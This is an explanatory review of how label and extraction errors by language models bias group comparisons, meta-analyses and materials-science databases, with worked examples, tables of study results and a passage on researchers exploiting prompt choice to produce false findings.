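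A patient count can be checked against the number in the paper, but a label often has no such definite answer, because careful readers can apply the same codebook differently. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) each labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, using shared codebooks but not discussing the difficult cases. On average, any two of them agreed on 98.7% of texts for negative campaigning but only 53.3% for emotive rhetoric, about the rate expected from coin flips.

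### What label errors do to a comparison

Two rates describe how well a model assigns a yes-or-no label. Sensitivity, another name for recall, is the share of texts in the category that the model labels correctly. Specificity is the share of the other texts that it correctly leaves out. If a share *p* of a group's texts belong to the category, the model will report a share of

*q* = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity).

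The first term is the texts it labels correctly, and the second is the false positives. If the error rates are the same in two groups, subtracting one reported share from the other gives

*q*₁ − *q*₂ = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose 40% of one party's speeches and 30% of the other's are negative, and the model has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90 for both parties. The multiplier is 0.75 (0.85 + 0.90 − 1), so the measured gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.5. The direction of the gap is still right, as it will be for any model that does better than guessing.

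Differential error, where the error rate differs between the groups, can do much more damage. For example, the model might label one party's blunt style as negative, which would lower its specificity for that party alone. The table shows the effect if the groups are the same size and everything else stays the same.

| Specificity in the second group | Reported share, first group | Reported share, second group | Gap | Overall accuracy |
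|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 40.0% | 32.5% | 7.5 points | 88.3% |
| 0.80 | 40.0% | 39.5% | 0.5 points | 84.8% |
| 0.75 | 40.0% | 43.0% | −3.0 points | 83.0% |

Accuracy falls by only about five points, but the wrong party now looks more negative. Even a more accurate model can do more harm. If 95% of labels are correct but every error is a false positive in the second party, the labels show 40% for both parties and the gap disappears. The risk is greater when one group is small. If the second party gave only a tenth of the speeches, half of its labels could be wrong at the same 95% accuracy. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that a model with 95% accuracy can still bias an estimate badly if its errors are related to the variables under study.

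The same problem affects numerical scores. In a short derivation, *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) considers a model that scores one group slightly too high and the other slightly too low. If a model rates one party's speeches half a point too high and the other's half a point too low, its average error is zero, but the measured difference between the parties is off by a full point.

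*Who Gets Counted?* (2026) examines models that infer people's demographic group from their names. It reports that with more than two categories, errors can push a gap in either direction even without such favouritism. Models also refuse to classify some names, and accuracy scores usually exclude these refusals. The researchers expect refusals to be more common for ambiguous names and for certain groups, so a high score may reflect only the easier cases.

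### A precise label that misses the better-paid jobs

Errors can also affect the variable that divides the data into groups. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) used a 7-billion-parameter model to label 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not, then compared the two groups' salaries, adjusting for other differences between the jobs. With the model's labels, remote jobs paid about 9% more. After a correction based on a checked sample of postings, they paid about 15% more.

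Researchers often check only a model's precision, by reading some of the items it flagged, and that check would not have revealed this problem. The model rarely flagged a job wrongly. When it seemed to, the posting's text usually did describe a remote job, and the employer had filled in the remote-work field incorrectly. Compared with that field, the model made about 300 false positives and 2,600 misses, and it agreed with the field for about 92% of postings.

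But it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and those paid about 8% more than similar ones it found. It tended to catch short postings that mentioned remote work at the top and to miss long ones that mentioned it once. Long postings are usually for better-paid jobs, so the misses lowered the average salary of the "remote" group and raised that of the other group. When Farahat kept the number of misses the same but chose them at random, about two-thirds of the bias disappeared.

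Labelling ten times as many postings would cut the margin of error by about two-thirds but would not reduce the bias in the estimate. Farahat drew 200 new samples from the data, each as large as the original, and the usual 95% confidence interval never contained the corrected value.

### How often the conclusions change

Baumann and colleagues (2025) measured how often label errors change a study's result. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, on subjects such as misinformation, humour and the ideology of party manifestos. They had 18 models label the texts with at least five prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels.

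Baumann and colleagues used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. For each one, they split a dataset into two groups and tested whether a label was more common in one of them, for example whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test once with the human labels and again with each set of model labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels showed a statistically significant difference that the human labels did not, failed to show one that the human labels did, or showed one in the opposite direction.

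| Labels from | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random choice | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The first percentage covers hypotheses for which the human labels showed no significant difference, and the next two cover those for which they did. The overall risk weights both kinds equally. Labels from the strongest models led to a wrong conclusion about a third of the time. Labels from the smallest models did so about half the time, which is hardly better than random labels. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by about 40% on average.

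The researchers generated many of the hypotheses themselves, about half of them by splitting texts on a keyword, so "one in three" doesn't mean that a third of published studies using these models are wrong. The figure also depends on the cutoff for statistical significance. If the p-value is 0.06 with the human labels and 0.04 with the model's, the conclusion counts as wrong even though the two estimates may be almost the same. False differences were most common near the cutoff, where the rate approached 70%. But errors were also frequent far from it, so borderline cases explain only part of the problem.

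Accurate labels reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion but didn't remove it. In one task, some labels with an F1 score of 93% had a 50% risk, and in another, some with an F1 score of 96% had a 16% risk. For some tasks, the models' errors did more harm than the same number of random errors would have, as expected if the errors were differential. High agreement among the human coders didn't predict a low risk.

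### Choosing a convenient prompt

The rates above describe accidents, in which a researcher picks a reasonable model and prompt and gets a wrong answer. A researcher can also try many combinations and report the one that gives the desired result. By choosing a combination for each hypothesis, Baumann and colleagues could produce a false difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real one, hide 98.1% of the real differences, and reverse 68.3% of the real differences.

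These percentages are high partly because 18 models and at least five prompts give a dishonest researcher 90 or more chances to find a false positive, and even a sound method will sometimes produce one over that many attempts. Using only the seven best models reduced the first two figures to about 70% and 68%. That is still a serious problem, because a reviewer would have no obvious reason to object to any of those models. Trying another prompt also costs almost nothing, whereas hiring a new team of coders for each attempt would be slow, expensive and hard to hide.

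Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their model and prompt in advance and report every combination they try. But someone could still test combinations secretly before registering one. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes committing to a model that hasn't been released yet, so that nobody can search for a convenient prompt on it beforehand. Its researchers found seven combinations that produced the desired false result with an existing model, then repeated the analysis with the first eligible model released afterwards. Six of the seven no longer produced the false result, though seven is a small sample.

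### What the remedies cost

For honest researchers, Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways to reduce the risk, using between 25 and 1,000 human labels. The main options were:

| Remedy | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse only the human labels | With 1,000 labels, the overall risk falls to about 20% | Experts must label the texts, and a small sample can miss real differences |
| Use human labels where they exist and the model's elsewhere | Misses fewer real differences | Finds false differences in 30 to 38% of cases |
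| Use the human labels to correct the estimate statistically | One method cut false differences to the intended 5% with only 100 human labels | Can miss far more real differences, by up to 60 percentage points |
| Use the human labels to choose the best model | Lowers the overall risk by about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o | Requires human labels and several models |

The most effective option on average was to discard the model's labels and analyse 1,000 human ones. However, that comparison used only GPT-4o and older or smaller models. The best choice also depends on which mistake matters more. Researchers announcing a new discovery should worry most about false differences, but those screening for effects to study later may prefer not to miss any.

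Adding examples or a more detailed task description to the prompt explained almost none of the variation in risk after the researchers accounted for accuracy and the task itself. All the factors they examined together explained only about 15% of the variation, so a researcher can't easily tell in advance which analyses will go wrong.

### Do newer models solve the problem?

Better models reduce the risk. In the Llama family, it fell by about 14 percentage points from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, and by another 5 from 8 billion to 70 billion. All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones were available by December 2026, so the risk for current leading models may be well below one in three.

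Newer models can still produce wrong results. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) describes a dataset in which GPT-5.5-mini, given no examples, mislabelled 48% of the rows. The errors were related to the party variable, and the estimated effect had the wrong sign. An encoder, a type of model often used to classify text rather than write it, gave nearly the same result as the human labels. In a second dataset, the models tended to make similar errors, so the choice of model barely affected the estimate. GPT-5.5-mini is a small model, and its result on the first dataset was the worst case in the study, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

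Choosing a model also means choosing a pattern of errors, as *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) puts it. Two models with the same accuracy can make different mistakes and produce different findings. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't include this uncertainty, because it reflects only which texts were in the sample.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated how much uncertainty the usual standard errors leave out. In one test, three judge models labelled 141 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe, using five wordings of the prompt and eight repeated runs. Differences between the judges, including their reactions to particular answers and prompts, accounted for 73% of the uncertainty in the average score. The overall effect of prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. In this test and another on political ideology, the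 usual standard errors were 53 to 70% too small, so the margins of error should have been about two to three times as wide. The wider margins apply when a researcher wants the result to hold for judges and prompts beyond those used.

Labelling more answers with the same judge doesn't remove this uncertainty. Messing estimates that using three judges and three prompts would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Running all five prompts eight times with all three judges would cut it by only another 5% at 120 times the original cost. But averaging can't remove a bias that all three judges share.

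Prompt wording can matter much more in other tasks. Messing cites a 2024 study in which formatting changes alone moved a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Repeated runs can differ too. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had four models label teachers' messages twice, with settings meant to minimise randomness. The two runs gave identical labels for 71.1% to 99.2% of the messages, depending on the model. To test how fragile a finding is, a researcher should therefore vary the model, the prompt and the run, and see whether the conclusion changes.

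### When people disagree too

The best argument for using models is that human labellers are also unreliable. Nakamura and colleagues labelled texts themselves and had 13 models label the same ones. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. In the seven studies where the people agreed most, their average alpha with each other was 0.61, and all but the oldest model scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. In the other seven studies, the people scored 0.28 with each other, and those same models scored 0.29 to 0.44 against them. Some much smaller models did about as well as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

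The models also had trouble with the same texts as the people. In the seven studies with higher agreement, the models matched a person's label about 89% of the time when the other two people agreed, but only 66% when those two disagreed. Much of what looks like model error may therefore come from unclear texts or instructions. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook for one study to include clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, agreement between people rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models improved too, though two small ones did worse with the longer instructions.

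The human standard in this comparison was fairly low. Nakamura and colleagues had no training or practice round for each task, and they based most of the codebooks on short descriptions in published articles. Members of a trained team would probably agree with each other more often. The study also measured agreement but not differential error. A model could match people as often as they match each other but make most of its mistakes in one party's speeches.

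Liu and colleagues tested whether human or model labels were better when the two disagreed. Three trained coders and five models applied a codebook with 72 categories to 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI assistant. The models agreed with the people much less than the people agreed with each other. But when an education expert compared pairs of labels without knowing their source, the expert preferred the human label about as often as the model's (265 cases to 250).

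The result depended a lot on the model. The expert preferred Claude Opus 4.8 to the human coders in 58.8% of decisive comparisons, but GPT-4o in only 39.8% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37.3%. The result also depended on the category. When only a model or only a person had applied the label for English language skills, the expert endorsed 61% of the models' labels and 30% of the human ones, even though the human coders agreed with each other fairly well on that category. For teaching materials adapted to different ability levels, the expert endorsed 27% of the models' labels and 86% of the human ones. These figures rest on one expert's opinion and often on few cases, but they show that an even overall score can hide large errors by both models and people.

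People can also make differential errors. In the study of remote work, Farahat found suggestive but not conclusive evidence that a person was more inclined to label well-paid jobs as remote when they could see the salary.

Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range when texts are truly ambiguous, instead of forcing a decision on each one. The researcher calculates the result once with every ambiguous text outside the category and once with all of them inside it. Suppose 35% of one party's speeches and 25% of the other's are clearly negative, and another 10% of each party's speeches are ambiguous. The true shares lie between 35 and 45% and between 25 and 35%, so the gap could be anything from 0 to 20 points. A range that wide isn't very informative, but reporting a single gap of 10 points would overstate how precisely the gap is known.

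A better model can't make up for an incomplete codebook. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) simulated a study whose codebook left out part of the concept the researcher wanted to measure. The estimate remained biased even as the model's error rate approached zero, because the model was accurately applying an incomplete definition. Human labels based on the same codebook couldn't correct the bias either.

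### Checking labels without human coders

If human labels are unreliable, researchers need another way to test a model. *Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, proposes checking whether a model can use a label to write a text that resembles the original.

After the model labels a news item as negative, for example, it writes many new items on a similar subject, all meant to be negative, and software measures how similar they are in meaning to the original. To set a pass mark, the software repeats the comparison with generated texts, whose intended label is known, in place of the original. The label fails if the original is less similar to the new items than nearly all of these generated texts are.

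Two further checks guard against a model that is only self-consistent. When the model labels texts it generated, its labels must match the intended ones at least 90% of the time. Texts written for different labels must also differ enough in meaning. A model that called everything negative but always wrote positive texts would fail these checks.

Hansen first tried the method with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on five passages, including part of a bank's annual report and a Reddit comment. With three labels (positive, neutral and negative), all five passed. With five labels, the two passages that the model labelled "mostly negative" failed. When the model wrote new texts to fit that label, it then labelled them "mostly negative" only 5 to 7% of the time, so it was not using the label consistently.

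The larger test used 200 sentences from financial news that several people had already labelled. The people all agreed on 100 of the sentences and agreed less on the other 100. Hansen's method accepted 82% of the model's labels in the first group and 68% in the second. The model's labels matched the human labels for 92% of the first group and 65% of the second. In every disagreement, the people had chosen "neutral", while the model usually chose "positive". Hansen's method accepted about half of those positive labels, and some of the sentences reported news that could plausibly have raised a company's share price, as the model's label implied.

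That doesn't establish that the model was right, because neither method has a known correct answer to check against. Hansen's test also rejected some sensible labels, such as one for a passage that clearly discussed technology. It can miss an error if the model swaps two labels when reading and swaps them again when writing, though Hansen considers this unlikely. Margins can be very small, as when the bank report passed with a similarity score of 0.623 against a pass mark of 0.620.

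The method is cheaper than hiring experts and may help a researcher find categories that a model can't apply consistently. But it tests one text at a time, and the pass rate across a corpus could be high even if there is differential error. To check for that, a researcher would at least have to compare the pass rates in the groups under study.

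## How extraction errors change a meta-analysis

One wrong number can change the result of a meta-analysis because meta-analyses often pool only five or ten trials, while a dataset of labelled speeches may have thousands of rows. The size of the change depends on the weight of the trial with the error.

### Inverse-variance weighting

Some trials estimate a treatment's effect more precisely than others, usually because they have more patients. The standard error measures this precision, and its square is the variance. In inverse-variance weighting, each trial's weight is

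*w* = 1 / (standard error)²,

and the pooled effect is the weighted average

(*w*₁*y*₁ + *w*₂*y*₂ + …) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …),

where *y* is the effect in each trial. A trial with half the standard error of another gets four times the weight. The standard error of the pooled effect is 1 / √(sum of the weights), so a weight that is too large also makes the result look more certain than it is. An extraction error can therefore change a trial's effect, its weight or both.

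### A standard error stored as a standard deviation

Suppose five trials each have 100 patients per arm, a mean difference of 2 points and a standard deviation of 10. Each trial's standardized effect is 2/10, or 0.2, so the pooled effect is also 0.2.

The standard deviation describes how much patients differ from one another. The standard error of a group's mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group size. Papers may print either one after a "±" sign, which makes them easy to confuse. In a trial with 100 patients per group, a standard deviation of 10, and a difference of 2 between the group means, the standard error of each mean is 10/√100, or 1. If an extractor records that 1 as the standard deviation, the trial's standardized effect becomes 2/1, or 2.0, instead of 2/10, or 0.2.

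The variance of a standardized effect *d* is approximately

(*n*₁ + *n*₂) / (*n*₁*n*₂) + *d*² / (2(*n*₁ + *n*₂)),

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the group sizes. This gives a weight of 49.8 for each correct trial and 33.3 for the wrong one. The pooled effect is then

(4 × 49.8 × 0.2 + 33.3 × 2.0) / (4 × 49.8 + 33.3) = 0.46.

One misread number more than doubled the result. It moved the 95% confidence interval from 0.08–0.32 to 0.33–0.59, so the two intervals don't overlap.

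This calculation uses a fixed-effect model, which assumes that all the trials measure the same true effect. A random-effects model lets the true effect vary between trials and weights them more equally, which makes the distortion worse here. With a common version of the method, the pooled effect rises to 0.55 and the interval runs from −0.07 to 1.17, so five trials that actually had identical positive results look inconclusive. The error is easy to spot, though, because one trial's extracted effect is ten times that of the others.

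The same error has a different effect if the trials all use one scale and the analysis pools the raw differences. The difference in the affected trial is still 2 points, but its variance falls from 2 to 0.02, which multiplies the trial's weight by 100 and raises its share of the total weight from 20% to 96%. If all five trials agree, the pooled difference stays at 2 and only the confidence interval is wrong, at 1.73–2.27 instead of 0.76–3.24.

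If that trial had found a difference of −1 instead, the correct pooled result would be 1.4. The error changes it to −0.88, with an interval that excludes zero, so the treatment appears to have the opposite of its true effect even though every mean in the table is correct. A random-effects model reduces the distortion in this case, giving about 1.15.

### Swapped groups and missing trials

Swapping the treatment and control groups, as happened with the IPSOS survival times, reverses the sign of a trial's effect. Omitting a trial removes it from the average. The table shows how each error would change the fixed-effect result if it occurred in one of the five trials.

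| Error in one trial | Pooled standardized effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.08 to 0.32 |
| Standard error stored as standard deviation | 0.46 | 0.33 to 0.59 |
| Groups swapped | 0.12 | just below 0 to 0.24 |
| Trial omitted | 0.20 | 0.06 to 0.34 |

The swap moves the estimate less than the first error does, but it is harder to notice. An effect of −0.2 beside four of 0.2 looks like ordinary variation between trials, yet it makes the result statistically non-significant.

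The omission looks harmless only because the five trials agree. If their effects were 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, missing the two lowest would raise the pooled effect from 0.2 to 0.3. This could happen if researchers reported their weakest results only in a supplement that the model never received. Omissions are often a model's most common error, so they deserve as much attention as wrong numbers.

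In *MetaRigor*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) traced errors like these through automated reviews of real trials. They compared their own system with three others, all running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. One review needed deaths within 90 days from SELECT2, a trial of a procedure to remove blood clots after a stroke. The correct figures were 68 of 177 patients with the procedure and 71 of 171 without it. OpenHands CLI, a general-purpose agent, entered in-hospital deaths instead (42 of 178 and 44 of 174).

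The ratio of the two death rates is about 0.93 with either set of numbers, so this misattribution would barely change the trial's estimate in an analysis of risk ratios. But it would roughly halve the trial's weight. In an analysis of absolute differences, it would shrink the apparent benefit from 3.1 to 1.7 percentage points.

In another stroke trial, *meta-pipe* recorded 58 patients with a very poor outcome in the treatment group instead of 36. If the other numbers were right, this error made the trial's risk ratio 1.6 times its correct value. The wrong count went into the statistical calculations and the draft report. *meta-pipe* has no second, independent extractor, and its confidence scores come from the model itself and are not calibrated against real error rates.

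A third system, Codex CLI, returned only one of the six trials needed for another outcome. That was too few to pool, so someone would probably have noticed. If it had returned four, the analysis would have run normally despite the two missing trials.

### Correcting human errors in published reviews

The largest study of how extraction errors affect published results examined human extraction. In *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events* (2022), Xu, Yu and colleagues checked 201 reviews of treatment harms against the original sources. The reviews contained 829 meta-analyses of 10,386 trials. Xu and colleagues could not reproduce the data for 17.0% of the trials. They found at least one such trial in 66.8% of the meta-analyses and 85.1% of the reviews, although 83.1% of the reviews reported having two data extractors.

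Some of these entries may have been right, because in 29.9% of the problem cases the outcome's definition was unclear and the reviewers hadn't explained where their numbers came from. Others were plainly wrong. One review recorded 482 patients with heart failure when the trial had 68, because the reviewers used the number who stopped treatment due to toxicity.

To see how much the errors mattered, Xu and colleagues corrected and reanalysed 288 meta-analyses, leaving out those with unclear outcome definitions.

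| Change after correction | Share of the 288 meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Effect changed by at least 20% | 12.8% |
| Effect changed by at least 50% | 4.5% |
| Effect changed direction | 3.5% |
| Result gained or lost statistical significance | 6.6% |

Most of the changes were small, but a few were large. One odds ratio fell from 3.82, a statistically significant increase in harm, to 0.93, which was not significant. All 288 meta-analyses contained at least one error, so these shares don't apply to meta-analyses in general.

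Errors may be more frequent when reviewers calculate standardized mean differences, which require six numbers from each trial (a mean, a standard deviation and a group size for each arm). Xu and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Gøtzsche and colleagues, who checked two randomly chosen trials from each of 27 meta-analyses. In 17 of the 27 (63%), at least one of the two trials had an error, so at least 31% of the trials checked had errors. Even so, Xu and colleagues interpret earlier research on continuous outcomes as showing that errors usually have only a minor effect on the pooled result.

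Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, reached a similar conclusion by redoing ten meta-analyses of health treatments. Two researchers screened the papers and extracted the data without seeing the original results. Of the 46 trial estimates that the original and new teams both produced, 19 (41%) differed for reasons other than the software. Only a few of these differences came from outright errors by the original reviewers, and more came from reading values off plots or from unclear rules about which result to use.

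After the researchers resolved the discrepancies they could, five of the ten pooled results still differed from the originals by more than 10% in the estimate or the width of its confidence interval. None of the ten changed direction or statistical significance, but with such a small sample, the true share that would change could be as high as 28%. Two results did change direction or significance in extra analyses that handled uncertain data differently.

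These findings are more consistent than they may seem. If errors change the significance of 6.6% of the meta-analyses that contain them, there is about a 50% chance that a sample of ten such meta-analyses will include no change in significance. The effect of an error also depends on the number of trials. Recording a standard error as a standard deviation raises the pooled effect from 0.20 to 0.46 with five trials, but only to 0.26 with twenty.

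Extraction errors distort results more when the outcome is rare. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a trial has two groups of equal size, with two deaths in the first and one in the second. Recording one death too few in the first group halves the risk ratio from 2 to 1. The same miscount would barely change the ratio in a trial with 200 deaths.

The effect of an error also depends on its type. One review that Xu and colleagues examined had swapped the sizes of two groups, 53 and 55, which makes almost no difference. Swapping the groups' results, however, can reverse the trial's finding. One error can therefore be enough to make a review's conclusion wrong, even though many minor errors might not change it.

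### Results recomputed from model-extracted data

Few studies have recalculated a published meta-analysis with data a model extracted from the papers and compared the results. *Agreement between ChatGPT and human-derived multilevel meta-analyses* describes several studies in which ChatGPT reproduced pooled results from ready-made summary tables. Those studies tested its calculations but did not test whether it could find the right numbers in papers.

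The most direct test is *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (Lu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), which repeated a meta-analysis of intercropping, the practice of growing two crops together. The original found that intercropping uses land more efficiently when the crops' growing periods overlap less. Lu and colleagues had six open-weight language models extract data from 90 of the original's 100 papers, then fitted the same statistical model to each dataset.

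With the data that humans extracted from those 90 papers, the slope was 0.290 (confidence interval 0.166 to 0.413), meaning the land-use ratio rises by 0.29 as the growing periods go from full overlap to none. When the models extracted the data with a single direct prompt, all six slopes were positive and five were statistically significant, but they were generally too large. Systems with several steps or agents did no better overall.

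The closest estimate, 0.295 from Qwen3.6 27B, was probably partly luck. Its confidence interval included zero, and the model produced no table for 42 of the 90 papers. Missing papers can change the estimate substantially, since the human data give a slope of only about 0.211 for all 100 papers. Lu and colleagues also matched the models' records with the human ones before the analysis, which may have removed some spurious entries. They conclude that model-extracted data can help researchers explore a question but can't replace human-checked data for precise estimates. They didn't test the leading commercial models.

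In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) automated the whole process, including the search for studies. They used their system to test whether messages written by language models persuade people more than other messages do, and it produced a statistically significant pooled standardized effect of 0.143. The effect in an earlier human meta-analysis of the same question was 0.020.

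The researchers describe this as close agreement because the difference is less than 0.20. That margin is too generous for such a small effect, since a result of −0.18 would also have counted as close agreement. Extraction errors explain at most part of the difference, because the system included eight studies and the human review seven, with only five in common. For the seven individual effects that appeared in both analyses, the correlation was 0.69, which suggests that some of the extracted or calculated values differed too.

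*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* used an AI system to repeat and update an issue of Cochrane reviews. Two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it. These changes provide little evidence about the effect of unchecked extraction errors, because the system found 114 eligible studies while the original reviewers had 64, and people checked its output before the analysis.

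*Automatically Extracting Numerical Results from Randomized Controlled Trials with Large Language Models* (2024) measured how far GPT-4's extraction errors moved each trial's effect. For outcomes such as pain scores, GPT-4 got all the required numbers right in 48.7% of cases, and the average error in the standardized effect was 0.29, which is larger than the entire effect in the five-trial example. For yes-or-no outcomes, it got all the numbers right in 65.5% of cases, and the average error was equivalent to an odds ratio about 11% off.

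Summary statistics can be wrong even when most of the entries behind them are right. In one of Tan and D'Souza's tasks, the models extracted data with an F1 score of 0.66, but the summary calculated from it was correct only 20% of the time. In another, more than 60% of the answers were wrong because leaving out a single paper changed the mean. A mean counted as wrong may still be close enough to use, so these failure rates don't measure how often a conclusion would change.

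### When the same error recurs

Human errors partly cancel out. When Xu and colleagues corrected the 288 meta-analyses, the effect became smaller in 151 and larger in 137. But not all human errors are random. Some reviewers assumed that no harm had occurred when a paper didn't mention any, which tends to pull the result towards no difference.

A model may repeat the same misreading in every paper with a similar layout. Tan and D'Souza found that their models often identified the predictor from superficial cues, such as which variable the paper mentioned first. Relying on that cue would lead a model to mistake the outcome for the predictor wherever a paper names the outcome first.

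Suppose the extraction errors in *k* equally weighted trials have a standard deviation of *s*, and any two of them have a correlation of *r*. The standard deviation of the error in the pooled effect is then

*s* × √((1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*).

With 25 trials and *s* = 0.1, the pooled error is typically about 0.02 if the errors are independent. If their correlation is 0.2, the pooled error is typically about 0.05, and quadrupling the number of trials barely reduces it.

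Repeating the same error across trials can also remove the usual warning signs. If the model records the standard error as the standard deviation in all five trials, every effect becomes 2.0 and the trials agree perfectly. An effect that large should still make a reviewer suspicious. But if a model always recorded deaths in hospital instead of deaths within 90 days, the results could look consistent and plausible.

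Two review teams that use the same tool may enter the same wrong number for a trial they both include, and readers may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. Running the tool again may not expose the error. When Li and colleagues repeated identical prompts in preliminary tests, with settings meant to minimise randomness, the extracted content stayed the same. Other tools have given less stable answers, as Lagisz and colleagues found with Elicit.

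Researchers still know little about how often models repeat an error across many reviews. Measuring this would require running one tool on many reviews and recording the direction of each error as well as the error rate. One advantage of repeated errors is that a team that finds one can look for it in every review that used the tool, as long as the team knows which model, version and prompt produced each entry.

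## How extraction errors reach models trained on the data

An extracted number in a database mined from papers reaches everyone who trains a model on that database, whereas a meta-analysis uses such a number once. In materials science, these models learn how a property depends on a material's composition and structure, then predict it for untested materials. Sundaram, Prusty and Batra (2026), in *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction*, put the typical precision and recall of the best language-model pipelines between the high 80s and the mid-90s, in percent. They consider low precision the worse problem, because a missing entry only makes the database smaller, while a wrong one goes unnoticed until someone checks it independently.

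Some pipelines make fewer errors. In *Reliable End-to-End Material Information Extraction from the Literature*, Wang, Raj and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's o3-mini to extract 47 features of each alloy in 100 papers. When the model worked in stages and recorded the source text behind each value, it missed 13 of the 396 alloys and added none that didn't exist. In a single pass, it missed 37 and added 12 that didn't exist. The staged version's precision was 97.8%, so about one entry in 45 was still wrong. The true precision may be slightly lower, because the experts finished their reference data after comparing it with model output.

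### Values that experts also misread

Some wrong values are already in the papers from which data is extracted. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Literature Data Mislead Artificial Intelligence in Materials Discovery*, describe problems they encountered while building a database of solid electrolytes, which carry ions through a battery in place of a liquid. The main property is ionic conductivity, which measures how easily the ions move and is usually given in siemens per centimetre (S/cm).

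In 9 of 83 papers on gel electrolytes (10.8%), the conductivity in the text disagreed with the paper's figure. One paper's text gives 7.2 × 10⁻⁴ S/cm at 25 °C, but its figure shows that value near 30 °C. An extractor that copies either version accurately could still store a wrong value.

Unclear axes can cause much larger errors. In another example, the same plotted point could represent a conductivity of 7.2 × 10⁻⁴, 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ or 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ S/cm, depending on the base of the logarithm and whether the axis shows the logarithm of conductivity or of conductivity multiplied by temperature. The highest reading is 300 times the lowest, yet all three are plausible for a solid electrolyte.

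One such error reached a database that researchers used for machine learning. The original paper plotted conductivity times temperature, with the conductivity in siemens per metre. The database treated the unit as siemens per centimetre, which made the stored conductivity 100 times too high. Specialists in solid electrolytes had built the database, and Wang and colleagues report that people who know the field repeatedly make this kind of mistake, so replacing a language model with an expert would not eliminate such errors. Nobody retrained the model trained on this database with the corrected value, so the error's effect on its predictions is unknown.

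### Right numbers in the wrong slots

*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* traces extraction errors further, in a database of Pockels coefficients. These describe how strongly an electric field changes the way a crystal bends light, which matters for devices that put electrical signals onto optical fibres. A crystal has several coefficients, each with a label for the directions it involves. Each coefficient can also have two values, one for a crystal that is free to deform and one for a crystal held rigid. A language model can therefore copy a number correctly but record it under the wrong coefficient or the wrong condition.

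GPT-4o extracted 816 candidate values from 43 papers. Automatic checks accepted 414, held 215 for a person to review and rejected 187. Not all of the 402 values the checks stopped were errors. For example, 137 described properties outside the database's scope, and a strict rule held every label the program didn't recognise.

Other stopped values would have added errors to the database. In 86 cases, the paper was only quoting a value from elsewhere or using it for comparison, and the database would have counted it as a new measurement, often of the wrong material. Another 20 values had to be mistakes because they were nonzero where the crystal's symmetry requires a coefficient of exactly zero.

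The researchers then compared 112 accepted values from three benchmark papers with reference data that people had prepared by hand.

| Result of the comparison | Accepted values |
|---|---|
| Matches the reference | 64 |
| Number 2 to 5% off | 4 |
| Right number, wrong direction label | 11 |
| Right number, wrong mechanical condition (free or rigid) | 2 |
| Wrong by a power of ten | 4 |
| Coefficient not in the reference | 17 |
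| Number not in the reference | 10 |

Values in the last two rows could be correct but missing from the reference. The researchers counted 30 of the 112 (27%) as definitely defective: the 17 with a wrong label, condition or power of ten, and 13 that had an impossible label or contradicted their source text.

They also tried a set of checks that need no reference data, and these caught 21 of the 30. One used a physical relation between three properties of the same crystal. A piezoelectric stress coefficient of 5.16 C/m² and a stiffness of 25 GPa imply a strain coefficient of

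5.16 / (2 × 25 × 10⁹) = 1.03 × 10⁻¹⁰ m/V,

or 103 picometres per volt. The database had 10.73. The paper had used a unit ten times larger, and the pipeline had changed the unit without changing the number. Most of the nine errors that the checks missed were right numbers under a label that the crystal's symmetry allows, so no law of physics ruled them out.

The three papers are old and dense with tables, and one is a scan, so 27% is probably too high for a typical modern paper. The pipeline also did poorly across a wider set of 16 papers, with 51% precision and 48% recall against 303 hand-read values. Models newer than GPT-4o may do better.

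Even a correct number can be useless for training if its conditions are missing. Of 232 accepted electro-optic records, between 39% and 72%, depending on which conditions are compared, matched another record from the same paper in material, label and recorded conditions but had a different value. Both values may be right if, for example, the records leave out the crystal's phase. A model trained on such records receives identical inputs with conflicting answers.

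### A benchmark with known errors

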